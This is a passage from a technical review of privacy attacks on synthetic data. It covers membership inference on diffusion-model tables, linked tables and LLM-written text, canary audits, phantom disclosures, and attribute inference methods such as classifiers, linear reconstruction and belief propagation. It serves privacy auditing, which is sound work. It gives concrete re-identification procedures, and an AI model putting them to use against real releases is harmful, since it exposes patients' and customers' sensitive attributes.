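German and colleagues came second in the black-box track for linked tables. The runner-up in the other black-box track combined a DOMIAS score, distances to the nearest synthetic rows and the output of a shadow-model attack.

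The winners describe their method in *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025). A diffusion model learns to remove noise from real rows, so it should do this slightly better for rows it has already seen. The white-box attacker adds known noise to a target record, has the model estimate that noise, and measures the error:

error = ‖estimated noise − added noise‖²

The result depends heavily on which random noise the attacker adds. With a single noise pattern, the attack found about 25% of TabDDPM's members at the 10% false positive rate. Wu and colleagues therefore tried 300 noise patterns at each of seven noise levels. They gave the 2,100 errors to a small neural network trained on errors from the practice models to tell members from non-members. This raised the share of members found to 45%.

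In the black-box tracks, the attackers didn't have the model, so they trained a substitute diffusion model on the release and measured its errors. If the release carries traces of Marta's record, the substitute's error on her record will be slightly lower too.

The organisers chose ordinary transactions as targets, without looking for the most exposed ones, so the 25% rate may understate the risk to those. How much a guess reveals again depends on the prior. When the best black-box attack guesses "member", it is right 71% of the time if half the candidates are members, but only 12% of the time if 5% are. The best white-box attack is right 20% of the time in the 5% case.

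The competition did not settle whether some diffusion models are safer than others. Attacks on TabSyn scored lower than attacks on TabDDPM, but few contestants attacked TabSyn, and nobody tested other families of generators under the same rules.

### Training length, model size and the amount of output

The institute and four companies then reran the winning attack, changing one setting at a time. The results appear in the Vector Institute's white paper *Privacy Potions for Production*. All figures below are true positive rates at a 10% false positive rate on the same bank data.

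Longer training greatly increased the leakage. After 5,000 training steps, neither version of the attack did better than guessing. After the default 200,000 steps, the white-box attack found 43% of members and the black-box attack 20%. After 500,000 steps, these figures were 52% and 28%. Stopping early seems to reduce leakage with little loss of data quality. After 50,000 steps, the black-box attack found only 11% of members, and several measures of data quality were already about as good as at the default.

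The white paper warns that larger models leak more, but its figures show this only up to the default network size. The black-box rate rose from 13% for the smallest network to 25% for the default. A network twice as wide as the default, with two more layers, leaked hardly any more (also 25%).

The size of the training set and the amount of output mattered together:

| Training records | White-box | Black-box, output as large as the training set | Black-box, output ten times as large |
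|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57% | 34% | 48% |
| 20,000 | 46% | 24% | 33% |
| 50,000 | 19% | 11% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 14% | 10% | 11% |

More training data gave more protection partly because the experiment kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model saw each record less often when the dataset was larger. A hospital that trains for longer because it has more patients may lose some of this protection.

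With enough extra synthetic rows, the black-box attack approaches the white-box rate. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward and colleagues found a much smaller effect, but they tested synthetic datasets only up to three times the size of the training set. For a small table, it is fairly clear that the hospital should publish no more rows than researchers need.

The experiments also suggest that an attacker needs fewer shadow models and less accurate reference data than assumed. The black-box attack found 24% of members with one shadow model and 27% with fifty. Replacing half of the columns in the attacker's reference data with random values lowered the black-box rate only from 25% to 24%. Wrong guesses about the generator's settings could weaken the attack much more. If the attacker trained the shadow models for only 5,000 steps when the real model had trained for 200,000, the attack was no better than guessing.

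### People whose records span several tables

In MIDST, extra tables did not help the attackers, and the winners ignored them. This is surprising, because a bank customer with many linked transactions gives an attacker more information than a single row. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2026) argue in *Finding Connections* that the existing attacks had no way to use the links.

In their artificial example, every customer in the training data has 100 transactions and every other customer has one. The values in the rows follow the same distribution for both groups. An attacker who counts transactions can identify every member, but a distance attack on the customer table is no better than guessing.

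Their own attack, MT-MIA, treats a customer and all the linked rows as one object. A neural network trained on the release compresses each object into a short list of numbers, and the attacker measures the distance from the target's list to the nearest synthetic one. The attacker needs no reference data or knowledge of the generator. In the artificial example, the attack reached an AUC of 0.999.

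They also trained generators on 1,000 units from real databases, such as a household with all its members. When RelDiff, a recent generator, was trained on Californian census data, MT-MIA identified about 15% of the training units with no false positives, while the best single-table attack identified none. For ClavaDDPM, the generator in MIDST's linked-table tracks, MT-MIA identified 7% on the same data and the best single-table attack again identified none. The improvement was much smaller on some other data. For ClavaDDPM on Airbnb records, for example, MT-MIA identified 1% and the best single-table attack none.

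The attacker in these tests holds the target's complete set of linked records, which is a strong assumption for a bank customer. But the attack shows that testing row by row can miss leaks. If a generator always learns from a person's whole set of records, recognizing any one of them shows that the rest were also in the training data. A hospital that tests only its patient table could miss a leak through its prescriptions table.

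### Why no single attack is enough

Ward and colleagues built *Synth-MIA* to compare attacks that need only the released synthetic data and, in some cases, reference data. They ran the attacks on nine generators and 48 public datasets. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC most often, but in only 25% of cases, and every attack came first in some.

Gen-LRA reverses the question behind DOMIAS. The attacker estimates the density of the reference data twice, once with the target record added and once without it, and checks how much the addition improves the fit to nearby synthetic rows:

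score = Π (density with the target added ÷ density without it)

The product runs over the synthetic rows closest to the target. If adding Marta's record makes those rows much more likely, the generator has probably learned from it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* (Ward, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, reports another comparison, covering 1,525 runs on 35 datasets. Gen-LRA again did not always come first, but it did so more than twice as often as any other attack.

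The attacks give different results because generators fail in different ways. One generator may copy a few rows almost exactly, which a distance attack will detect. Another may produce slightly too many rows around each member, which a density ratio detects better. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward and colleagues therefore recommend running every available attack and reporting the result of the most successful one.

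This is sensible for a cautious hospital, but it inflates the score. In a table of 1,000 rows, their split leaves 100 non-members for the test. Even a random score would rank about 1% of members above all 100 non-members, and the best of ten unrelated random scores would do so for about 3%. They find an average of 2.6% to 5.3% of members without any false positives, depending on the generator, so some of that may be luck. A hospital can avoid the problem by choosing the best attack on half of the test records and measuring it on the other half.

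### What a failed attack shows

If every attack on a hospital's synthetic data fails, that is only limited evidence that the data is private. In a 2020 competition on synthetic data, no attacker beat guessing on even half of the datasets. Van Breugel and colleagues later developed DOMIAS, which did much better than earlier black-box attacks by adding reference data. They warn that DOMIAS can show a leak, but its failure does not certify that the data is private.

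Several times since, one attack has missed leakage that another found. Wu and colleagues found that SecMI, a leading attack on image diffusion models, performed close to guessing on models from which their own attack later identified almost half the members. DOMIAS also performed close to guessing on generators that MAMA-MIA could attack. Ward reports that an attack based on memorized strings of digits identified members almost perfectly for some language-model generators, and argues that attacks which treat a row as a point in space cannot detect this kind of copying.

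A failed attack shows that one method, used with a certain amount of knowledge, did not work on the records tested. This is useful evidence if the method is strong and the attacker in the test knows at least as much as a real one would, but it is weak evidence if the test was small. With 100 members and 100 non-members, the AUC of a useless attack typically varies by about 0.04 either way, so a single test of that size cannot reliably distinguish 0.50 from 0.55. Pooling 20 such tests, as the MIDST organisers did for their ranking, reduces the variation to about 0.01.

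## Membership inference from synthetic text written by language models

A hospital may also want to share its discharge letters. It can train an existing language model further on the real letters (fine-tuning), prompt it to write new ones, and publish those. The attacker then has thousands of documents but no tumour column in which to count cardiac sarcomas, and two letters can describe the same illness without sharing a sentence. If Marta's letter influenced the model, the only trace may be a few phrases that occur slightly more often than they would have without it.

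An attacker who has only the published letters can't prompt the model either. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an attack that prompts a model with the opening of a text and examines how the model continues it. Without that access, the attacker can examine only the text that the hospital's own prompts produced.

### Planting canaries

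Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, planted canaries to measure what such an attacker can learn. Canaries are artificial records that an auditor adds to the training data and then tries to detect. The auditor can choose texts that are likely to be exposed, and the detection rate gives a lower bound on ε.

The researchers used 43,296 excerpts from film reviews (SST-2) and 120,000 news articles (AG News). For each dataset they prepared 1,000 canaries, added a random half to the training data and kept the other half as non-members. In the main test they inserted each member canary 12 times, because a single copy leaves a weaker trace. They then fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B and prompted it to write as many texts as the real dataset contained, asking for a positive or negative sentence, or for news on a given topic.

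Their best attack fits a very simple language model to the synthetic texts by counting pairs of neighbouring words:

P(word | previous word) = (times the pair occurs + 1) ÷ (times the previous word occurs + vocabulary size)

The attacker multiplies these probabilities over the whole canary. Suppose the hospital's synthetic letters use 10,000 different words and contain "cardiac" 50 times. "Sarcoma" follows "cardiac" three times if Marta's letter was in the training data, and never otherwise. The pair's probability is then 4 ÷ 10,050 with her letter in the training data and 1 ÷ 10,050 without it, so this pair alone makes her letter four times as likely in the first case. Most pairs change the probability far less, but the product combines these small changes across the letter.

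The attacker divides the score by its average over four reference corpora, two from models trained with the canary and two from models trained without it. This corrects for phrases that are common anyway, as DOMIAS does for tables. The attacker must know a lot to do this, since Meeus and colleagues trained the reference models on the real private texts. They also tried a similarity attack, which averages the canary's similarity to the 25 synthetic texts closest to it, using either shared words or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

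The table gives AUCs for these attacks and for one that reads the canary's probability directly from the fine-tuned model.

| Canaries | Fine-tuned model | Word pairs | Shared words | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, real excerpts | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| Film reviews, unusual generated texts | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.547 | 0.530 |
| News, real articles | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.590 | 0.565 |
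| News, unusual generated texts | 0.996 | 0.654 | 0.552 | 0.506 |

The gap is even larger when few false positives are allowed. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack on the model found 97% of the unusual film review canaries, while the word-pair attack found 4%. A canary had to occur 8 to 16 times as often to be as detectable in the synthetic text as in the model.

Word pairs worked better than similarity because the model rarely copied long passages. In a later test on the film reviews with 50-word canaries, about 30 of a canary's word pairs appeared in the synthetic text when the canary was a member, and about 28 when it was not. Eight-word sequences almost never appeared in either case. Even for the canary that the attack identified most confidently, the longest copied passage was 52 of its 296 characters.

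### Why a strange canary leaves few traces

Auditors who attack a model directly prefer strange canaries, such as random words, and measure strangeness by perplexity. A perplexity of 31 means that a language model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 31 equally likely words. The model can't predict a strange text from general knowledge of the language, so it has to store more details specific to that text during fine-tuning. The attack on the model therefore improved steadily as perplexity rose.

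The attack on the synthetic text improved at first, then did no better than guessing. A model that has memorized a string of random words is still unlikely to write it when the prompt asks for a film review. The sampling method made this even less likely. Meeus and colleagues drew each word from the smallest set of words that together had 95% of the probability, so the model could rarely start a strange passage.

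They therefore gave each canary an ordinary beginning, taken from a real text, and a strange ending that the original language model wrote at a high temperature (a setting that makes unlikely words more common). A model trained on the canaries may start a review normally and then continue with the memorized ending. In the test, they kept overall perplexity at 31 and inserted each member canary 16 times.

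| Ordinary words at the start | AUC, film reviews | AUC, news |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 0.715 | 0.646 |
| 20 | 0.725 | 0.716 |
| 30 | 0.760 | 0.710 |
| Whole text | 0.741 | 0.676 |

With 500 members and 500 non-members, an AUC can vary by about 0.015 in either direction by chance. On film reviews, the gain from 0.673 to 0.760 is too large to be due to chance, but the mixed canaries' lead over wholly ordinary texts could be.

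### A stronger reader of the same text

The word-pair model is crude, and a better attack finds more leakage. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned a second large language model on the synthetic text and attacked that model instead. The score is the canary's log-probability under this second model minus its log-probability under the same model before fine-tuning. Influences too faint to detect in any one document can add up in the second model's parameters.

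The test used the Enron emails, a public collection of the company's correspondence, with 3,000 member canaries each inserted 10 times into the training data, and 100,000 synthetic emails. The new attack was far stronger than counting word pairs. It could also complete the last 10 tokens (words or parts of words) of some canaries from the first 50, so private wording can be recovered from synthetic text alone. Attacking the original model was still much easier.

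Their results also qualify the advice about strange canaries. Truly random words were the hardest canaries to detect from the synthetic emails, while the easiest were those that a language model wrote at a very high temperature, which look almost like random words. Some of the traces that seemed to vanish in the earlier experiments may have been too subtle to detect from word pairs. Mitchell's team also sampled from all possible words, without the 95% cut-off, which gave strange text more chance to appear.

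### Real texts that occur only once

Marta's letter is a real text rather than a canary, and the hospital has one copy of it. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) tested real texts inserted once, choosing those least like the rest. They used four datasets of 604 to 5,102 texts each and fine-tuned a small language model without differential privacy. On three datasets, the best attack had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 and found 34% to 61% of members at a false positive rate of at most 5%.

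These scores are higher than those for the repeated canaries, probably in part because each text has more influence in a small dataset. The fourth dataset consisted of hospital discharge summaries. The AUC was only 0.64 for summaries with unusual wording but 0.77 for those with rare combinations of diagnoses, so a hospital that checked only for unusual wording would have missed the more exposed patients.

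Sun and colleagues picked the best of 32 scores after seeing the results, which makes the attack look stronger than it is. A classifier that chose its scores without seeing the test data still reached AUCs of 0.76 to 0.79 on the three datasets, so most of the leakage they measured is real. With differential privacy, the best AUCs were 0.52 to 0.65. This is weak evidence of remaining leakage, because each test had only about 50 members and the best of 32 uninformative scores could easily reach 0.6 by chance.

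### True and phantom disclosures

Suppose the synthetic letters contain a phone number that belongs to one of the hospital's patients. The model may have copied it from her letter, or it may have generated a plausible local number that happens to be hers. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a true disclosure and the second a phantom disclosure. A phantom disclosure is a match that would have been just as likely without the person's record. It can arise because the model learned a general pattern such as the area code, because it already produced numbers in that format, or because the number was in the web text used for its original training.

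To tell the two apart, the hospital needs a control group:

1. It assigns each patient's letter at random to a training half or a holdout half.
2. It generates synthetic letters from the training half only.
3. It lists details that occur in just one patient's letter across both halves, such as a phone number or a string of 11 to 20 words.
4. It counts how many of these details appear in the synthetic letters, separately for each half.

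If the generator learned nothing from individual letters, a match is equally likely to come from either half. The hospital rejects that hypothesis if the number of training matches reaches

threshold = m ÷ 2 + √(½ × Σ dᵢ² × ln(1 ÷ α))

Here m is the total number of matches, dᵢ is the number from patient i, and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, usually 5%. The formula squares dᵢ because all of a patient's matches fall in the same half. A hundred matches from one letter are therefore much weaker evidence than one match from each of a hundred letters.

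Amin and colleagues tested membership inference on fine-tuned models and on a common shortcut, in which a language model rewrites each real text. They told the rewriting model to leave out personal details and avoid copying sentences exactly.

| Method and data | Details counted | Training matches | Holdout matches | Learning detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, financial documents | personal details | 492 | 271 | yes |
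| The same with differential privacy (ε = 10) | personal details | 15 | 11 | no |
| Rewriting, job adverts | personal details | 116 | 5 | yes |
| Rewriting, newspaper comments | word strings | 1,358 | 10 | no |

In the first row, the threshold works out at about 423, well below the 492 matches observed. But the holdout half shows that chance alone produces about 271 matches, so training on the documents explains only some 220 of the 492. An auditor without a control group would have overstated the leak by more than double. (The documents and the people in them are fictitious.)

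The test did not detect learning from the newspaper comments, although they look like the worst leak in the table. A few comments supplied most of the matching strings, and those few could all have landed in the training half by luck. Amin and colleagues did find the leak with another test on the same data. They took the 5% of comments least like the others and scored each by how close its meaning was to the nearest synthetic text. This attack had an AUC of 0.93 because each synthetic comment was a rewording of one real comment, a kind of copying that exact matching would miss. For the fine-tuned models, the highest AUC of their attacks on individual records was 0.63.

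The method takes far less computation than training reference models, but the hospital has to keep part of its data out of the generator's training. It also measures only what the hospital's own training added. If the original model had already been trained on patients' details from the web, those details would appear equally in both halves and count as phantoms. A phantom can still harm a patient if their real phone number appears beside a diagnosis, even if it got there by chance.

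### Digit strings in generated tables

Language models that write tables can repeat a memorized sequence of digits while getting the rest of the row wrong. In *When Tables Leak*, Ward and colleagues look for such sequences with an attack called LevAtt. It converts each row into a string and finds the synthetic string that can be turned into the target by inserting, deleting or replacing the fewest characters (the smallest edit distance).

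Suppose Marta's row reads "34, 17.52, 2081" and a synthetic row reads "94, 17.52, 2081". The edit distance is 1, because one digit differs. An attack that compares numerical values would measure a 60-year difference in age and might rank the row as a poor match.

Ward and colleagues first tested models that receive 32, 64 or 128 real rows in the prompt and generate similar ones. Across 315 runs per model on 35 tables, the average AUC was 0.63 for LLaMA 3.3 70B, 0.58 for TabPFN v2 and 0.54 for GPT-4o-mini. But in the 20 runs with the highest AUC for each model, the average was 0.97 for both LLaMA and TabPFN, and in several TabPFN runs LevAtt identified every member without error. For GPT-4o-mini, the average of the top 20 was 0.60, about what chance would produce when selecting the highest results from 315 small tests.

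Writing digits as text can't be the whole explanation, because TabPFN is built for tables and generates each row one column at a time. Access to the real rows at every step may matter more.

Fine-tuned language models generally leaked less. RealTabFormer, one of the most accurate, had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.70 on five tables, and the attack performed close to random guessing on several others. The attack detected no leakage in CTGAN's output. RealTabFormer's leakage grew with the number of synthetic rows and with the number of digits per row, up to about 100 digits. Account numbers and precise timestamps are therefore a particular risk, and a hospital can drop or round many of them before training.

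An older method can be riskier than a language model for generating a small table. In *Risk In Context*, Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a range of other membership attacks on the same three prompted models and kept the highest AUC each time. LLaMA averaged 0.667, TabPFN 0.620 and GPT-4o-mini 0.587, while CTGAN and two other neural generators fell between 0.580 and 0.627. The older method, SMOTE, which creates rows by blending neighbouring real ones, reached 0.831.

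Byun and colleagues also found higher scores with fewer real rows. LLaMA's AUC was 0.713 with 32 rows and 0.625 with 128. Part of this difference may come from picking the best attack, which inflates the score more in a smaller test. But Ward and colleagues saw the same trend with LevAtt alone, so small tables probably do leak more.

Ward and colleagues also propose a defence that makes the model sample less likely tokens more often as it generates text. They tested it on two datasets, where it cut LevAtt's AUC from as much as 0.79 to about 0.55 with little loss of data quality. They tuned the defence against LevAtt and did not test it against attackers who know about it.

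## How attribute inference works

Unlike most membership attacks, attribute inference needs only part of the target's record. Marta's colleague, for example, knows her age, sex, district and type of tumour, and wants to find out her HIV status.

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of these attacks, divide the columns of the table into quasi-identifiers, which the attacker knows, and hidden attributes. An attack is then a function:

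(release, target's quasi-identifiers) → guesses for the target's hidden attributes

The attacker in their tests sees nothing else. They have no reference data, no access to the generator and no other patient's record.

### From looking up rows to training a classifier

Suppose the hospital's release, with rare tumours again merged into "other", includes these five invented rows:

| Synthetic row | Age | Sex | District | Tumour | HIV status |
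|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30–39 | F | Harbour | other | positive |
| B | 30–39 | F | Harbour | other | positive |
| C | 30–39 | F | Harbour | other | negative |
| D | 30–39 | F | Centre | other | negative |
| E | 30–39 | M | Harbour | lung | negative |

The simplest attack looks up the rows that match everything the colleague knows. Rows A, B and C match, and two of them are positive, so the colleague guesses "positive". *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that looks for groups of matching rows with little variety in the hidden attribute, because those allow the most confident guesses.

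A lookup fails when no row matches, as happens if the colleague wrongly believes that Marta lives in the Hill district. The colleague can then copy the HIV status of the most similar synthetic row. But rows A to D each differ from the colleague's description in one column, and two are positive and two are negative, so distance alone doesn't determine which status to copy.

A classifier can learn from the whole release which columns matter. The colleague goes through four steps:

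1. Choose HIV status as the column to predict, and age, sex, district and tumour as the inputs.
2. Train a classifier on all the synthetic rows.
3. Enter Marta's real age, sex, district and tumour.
4. Read off the predicted HIV status.

If six of the nine synthetic patients under 40 with an "other" tumour are positive, whatever their district, the classifier might predict "positive" for Marta even if the colleague has her district wrong. To reconstruct her whole record, the colleague trains one classifier for each hidden column, or a regression model if the column is numerical. Statisticians use the same methods to fill in missing data, so, as Golob and colleagues point out, every improvement in those methods also helps attackers.

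A membership attack can also infer the missing value. The colleague completes Marta's record once with "positive" and once with "negative", runs the attack on both versions, and keeps the one it rates as more likely to be a member. This takes one membership test for each possible value.

A correct guess doesn't prove that the release leaked Marta's record, because the attacker may have used a pattern that holds for the whole population.

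### A score that gives weight to rare values

Suppose 10 of the hospital's 1,000 patients are HIV positive. An attacker who calls everybody negative is right 99% of the time without looking at the release. Golob and colleagues therefore give each patient a weight, which is larger when the patient's true value is rarer:

weight = number of patients ÷ number of patients with the same value

score = 100 × total weight of the correct guesses ÷ total weight of all patients

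Each positive patient has a weight of 100 and each negative patient about 1.01, so the two groups have the same total weight. Calling everybody negative now scores 50. An attacker who finds 5 of the 10 positive patients and wrongly flags 50 of the negative ones scores 72, despite being right less often (94.5% of the time) than one who calls everybody negative.

An attribute's score equals the percentage of correct guesses among people with each value, averaged over the values. Always guessing the most common value scores 100 divided by the number of values, so the baseline is 50 for a yes/no attribute and 5 for one with 20 values. The overall score is the average over all the hidden attributes. Its baseline is about 10 on the Adult census data and about 42 on a diabetes survey with mostly yes/no questions, so scores from different datasets are not directly comparable.

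### Solving for everyone's secret at once

An attacker can train a classifier on the records in the release. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher, 2023) describes an attack that instead takes approximate counts from the release and uses them to work out one hidden column for everyone in the real table.

Their attacker needs to know much more than Marta's colleague does, namely every column except the secret one for every member. This could happen if an organisation publishes the same people's data twice, once as pseudonymised records without the secret column and once as synthetic data with it. Annamalai and colleagues point to a US survey of household income that exists both as real records and as a synthetic version combined with tax data.

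Suppose the attacker knows that Marta and Ana are the only women in their thirties in the real table, and that Ana and Ben are the only patients in their thirties from the Centre district. In the release, half of the women in their thirties are HIV positive, and none of the patients in their thirties from Centre are. If *t* is 1 for a positive patient and 0 for a negative one, this gives two equations:

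t(Marta) + t(Ana) = 1

t(Ana) + t(Ben) = 0

The second equation implies that Ana and Ben are HIV-negative, so Marta must be positive. The two groups together determine her status, even though neither consists of her alone.

In the first equation, the attacker multiplied the proportion in the release (one half) by the known real size of the group (two). Using proportions instead of counts taken directly from the release raised accuracy by up to 11 percentage points.

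A real release gives thousands of such equations, and they contradict each other because the generator doesn't reproduce every proportion exactly. The attacker therefore looks for the values of *t*, each between 0 and 1, that minimize the total error:

Σ over groups |estimated number of positives − sum of *t* over the people in the group|

Standard software for linear programs can solve this quickly. The attacker then rounds Marta's *t* to 0 or 1. In the tests, one attack took less than half an hour even with 100,000 groups and a million synthetic rows.

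Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on samples of 1,000 records from two datasets. In the first, a Californian census survey, the secret was the person's sex. In the second, a set of fire department calls, it was whether the responding unit offered advanced life support. Before training the generator, they replaced the target's secret with the result of a coin flip, so general patterns could not help the attacker and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the attack's accuracy against RAP, a generator that adjusts its rows until chosen counts match the real ones.

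| Synthetic rows | Accuracy, census | Accuracy, fire calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

The targets were random people whose known attributes were unique in the table, so the attack works on more than a few extreme cases. It works only if the generator reproduces many counts accurately and the release is large enough to show them. Against CTGAN, the attack did no better than guessing at any release size, but CTGAN's counts were also inaccurate, with an average relative error of at least 20%. Without differential privacy, none of the three main generators in the study had both an error below 20% and a best-attack accuracy below 60%.

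Groups defined by two known columns worked best, because one column gives too few groups and three give groups so small that their proportions are unreliable. For RAP on the fire data, increasing the number of counts from 1,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by more than 20 points.

The method is much less suited to attributes with many values. If the secret is one of 40 tumour types, the attacker has to solve a separate yes-or-no problem for each type, such as "breast cancer or not?", and pick the type with the highest result. This takes 40 times as much computing, and an error in any of the 40 solutions can make the final choice wrong. Most types also have few patients, so the estimates for them are less reliable. Annamalai and colleagues described this extension but did not test it.

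Golob and colleagues tried the attack on race, which has five values in the Adult dataset. It scored 34.5 and a random forest scored 33.9, so the extra computation barely improved the score. They considered the attack infeasible for tables with many hidden columns and many values.

The attack also did less well in their tests of yes/no attributes, where it did not come first in any of eight comparisons. For sex in the larger Adult test, for example, it scored 76.1 and a random forest scored 80.4. Annamalai and colleagues, by contrast, had found it up to 9.6 points more accurate than earlier attacks, including a classifier. The results probably differ because the studies used different synthetic data releases. The largest gain in the earlier study was against a million rows from RAP, while the later study did not include RAP and mostly used releases about as large as the training data.

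### Using links among the hidden attributes

When the colleague trains a separate classifier for each hidden column, the guesses can contradict each other. They might say that Marta is HIV negative but almost certainly attends the infectious diseases clinic. CoBP-RA, an attack by Golob and colleagues, uses such links to correct the guesses. It works as follows:

1. Train a random forest for each hidden attribute. For Marta, each forest gives a probability for every possible value.
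2. Measure how strongly each pair of attributes is linked in the release. Keep the strongest links that connect all the attributes without forming a loop. The known attributes are part of this tree, with their values fixed.
3. Find the 100 synthetic rows closest to Marta in the known attributes. For each link, compute how much more often two values occur together in these rows than they would by chance.
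4. Pass messages along the links. A message uses the probabilities for one attribute to raise or lower the probabilities for the attribute at the other end.
5. Multiply each forest's probabilities by the incoming messages and choose the most likely value.

This way of combining evidence is called belief propagation. Suppose the forests give Marta a 40% chance of being HIV positive and a 95% chance of attending the infectious diseases clinic. Of the 100 nearest rows, 10 are positive, 20 have the clinic and 8 have both. By chance we would expect only 2 with both (100 × 0.1 × 0.2), so "positive" and the clinic occur together 4 times as often as by chance. The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

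| | Infectious diseases clinic | Other clinic |
|---|---|---|
| HIV positive | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| HIV negative | 0.67 | 1.08 |

The message from clinic to HIV status averages these ratios, using the clinic probabilities as weights:

positive: 0.95 × 4.00 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 3.81

negative: 0.95 × 0.67 + 0.05 × 1.08 = 0.69

CoBP-RA then weakens the message by raising both numbers to a power between 0 and 1, which is lower the more uncertain the clinic is. The power is 1 if the clinic is known for certain and 0 if all clinics are equally likely, in which case the message has no effect. Here it is 0.71, which gives 2.60 and 0.77. Multiplying by the forest's probabilities gives 0.4 × 2.60 = 1.04 for positive and 0.6 × 0.77 = 0.46 for negative. If all other links are ignored, the chance that Marta is positive rises from 40% to 69%, so the guess changes from negative to positive.

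The ratios come from nearby rows because the forests have already used the known attributes. Across the whole release, HIV status and clinic might be correlated only because both depend on age. Using that correlation would count the evidence from Marta's age twice. Among patients similar to her in age and the other known attributes, a remaining correlation is more likely to be new evidence.

CoBP-RA can't use links that the generator failed to preserve. If the hidden attributes are independent in the release, it gives almost the same guesses as the random forests. It also leaves attributes with more than 50 values out of the tree, because 100 rows are far too few to estimate so many combinations.

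One simpler way to use the links is chaining, in which the attacker guesses one hidden attribute, treats the guess as known and uses it to guess the next. This hardly helped in the tests. Even when Golob and colleagues supplied the true values of the earlier attributes, a random forest's score rose by only 4 points on TabDDPM's output and by less on the output of two other generators. Chaining was therefore limited mainly by how little further information the releases contained, not by wrong early guesses.

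### The generator matters more than the attack

Golob and colleagues compared fourteen attacks and thirteen generators on five public datasets: Adult, the 1940 Arizona census, Californian housing, a survey of business owners and the diabetes survey. Two of the generators are de-identification methods, which alter or remove real records. The team's attacks had already placed first in a 2025 US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) exercise to recover hidden columns of the Arizona census data.

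The main comparison used 10,000 rows of the Adult dataset. The attacker knew each person's age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status, and guessed the other nine attributes. The table shows scores for some of the attacks and generators. TVAE is a neural generator that learns to compress and rebuild rows.

| Attack | Synthpop | TVAE | CTGAN | TabDDPM | MST (ε = 1) | Average of all releases |
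|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Logistic regression | 16.7 | 16.1 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 31.1 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 31.5 | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| Nearest synthetic row | 26.9 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 39.3 | 20.3 | 24.9 |
| Random forest | 28.8 | 24.1 | 21.2 | 38.9 | 22.1 | 26.5 |
| CoBP-RA | 30.7 | 27.6 | 24.9 | 40.4 | 23.5 | 28.2 |

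The averages cover nine generators, with MST at five privacy settings. CoBP-RA is the best attack on average, but it beats an ordinary random forest by less than two points. For any one generator, the three strongest attacks are within three points of each other.

Changing the generator makes a much larger difference. The random forest scored 16.0 against MST with its strictest privacy setting, 38.9 against TabDDPM and 52.3 against one of the de-identified releases. Even among the generators without differential privacy, its scores ranged from 20.5 to 38.9.

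As with membership attacks, a hospital should test its release with several attribute inference attacks. Logistic regression scored only 16.9 against TabDDPM, so a hospital that used nothing else would have missed most of the risk. The best attack also varies by generator. Naive Bayes, which treats each known attribute as separate evidence, did best against Synthpop but poorly against TVAE. It was also part of one of the winning NIST entries.

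Combining the attacks did not help further. Voting schemes scored no higher than CoBP-RA alone. An attacker who knew which attack was right about each person would have gained 11 points over the best single attack, but the known attributes did not show which one to trust.

The ranking of generators also depends on the data. On 1,000 rows of the diabetes survey, where the baseline was 42.5, copying the nearest synthetic row scored 75.7 against TabDDPM and 42.6 against CTGAN. On the business survey, no attack beat the baseline against TabDDPM, probably because the generator had learned little from 1,000 rows with 130 columns. Training TabDDPM on 100,000 rows of the diabetes survey instead of 1,000 made it safer, and the random forest's score fell from 75.1 to 47.7.

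*Neighborhood Watch* (2026) reports large differences between three generators, even though all three build synthetic rows by combining nearby real ones. The attacker predicts each column from similar rows, once using the synthetic release and once using other real data from the same population. For SMOTE, the release gave better predictions for almost every column. Avatar was slightly less exposed, and for Simulant the other real data gave better predictions for most columns.

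Scores vary widely between attributes, which the average doesn't show. Against TabDDPM on Adult, the random forest scored 77.9 on income, where guessing gives 50, but only 0.9 on a survey weight with 8,477 different values. It scored 90.0 on a numerical code for education, which restates the education level that the attacker already knew. That code is one of nine hidden attributes, so it contributes 10 points to the average of 38.9 without revealing anything new. A hospital should therefore look at the scores for sensitive attributes, such as HIV status, separately.

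### What the attacker already knows

Golob and colleagues also varied the known attributes on Adult and scored the attacks only on attributes that were hidden in every case. The figures are random forest scores, averaged over the generators.

| Known attributes | Score |
|---|---|
| Three: age, sex, race | 12.5 |
| Six: the same plus education, marital status, native country | 28.0 |
| Ten: the same plus occupation, type of employer, family relationship, working hours | 30.7 |

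The first three extra facts raised the score by 15.5 points, and the next four by only 2.7. The numerical education code probably explains most of the first jump, because the attacker learns education at this step and the code is one of only five attributes hidden in all three cases. If the score for the code alone rose from 10 to 85, the average over the five attributes would rise by 15 points. On the diabetes survey, going from 4 to 16 known attributes raised the random forest's score by only 1.6 points.

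Which attributes the attacker knows can matter more than how many. In another test on Adult, the attacker knew six attributes, either a demographic set or a set that included occupation and working hours. The random forest scored 24.2 with the demographic set and 27.8 with the other. Naive Bayes did worse with the second set, so which set helps the attacker more depends on the attack.

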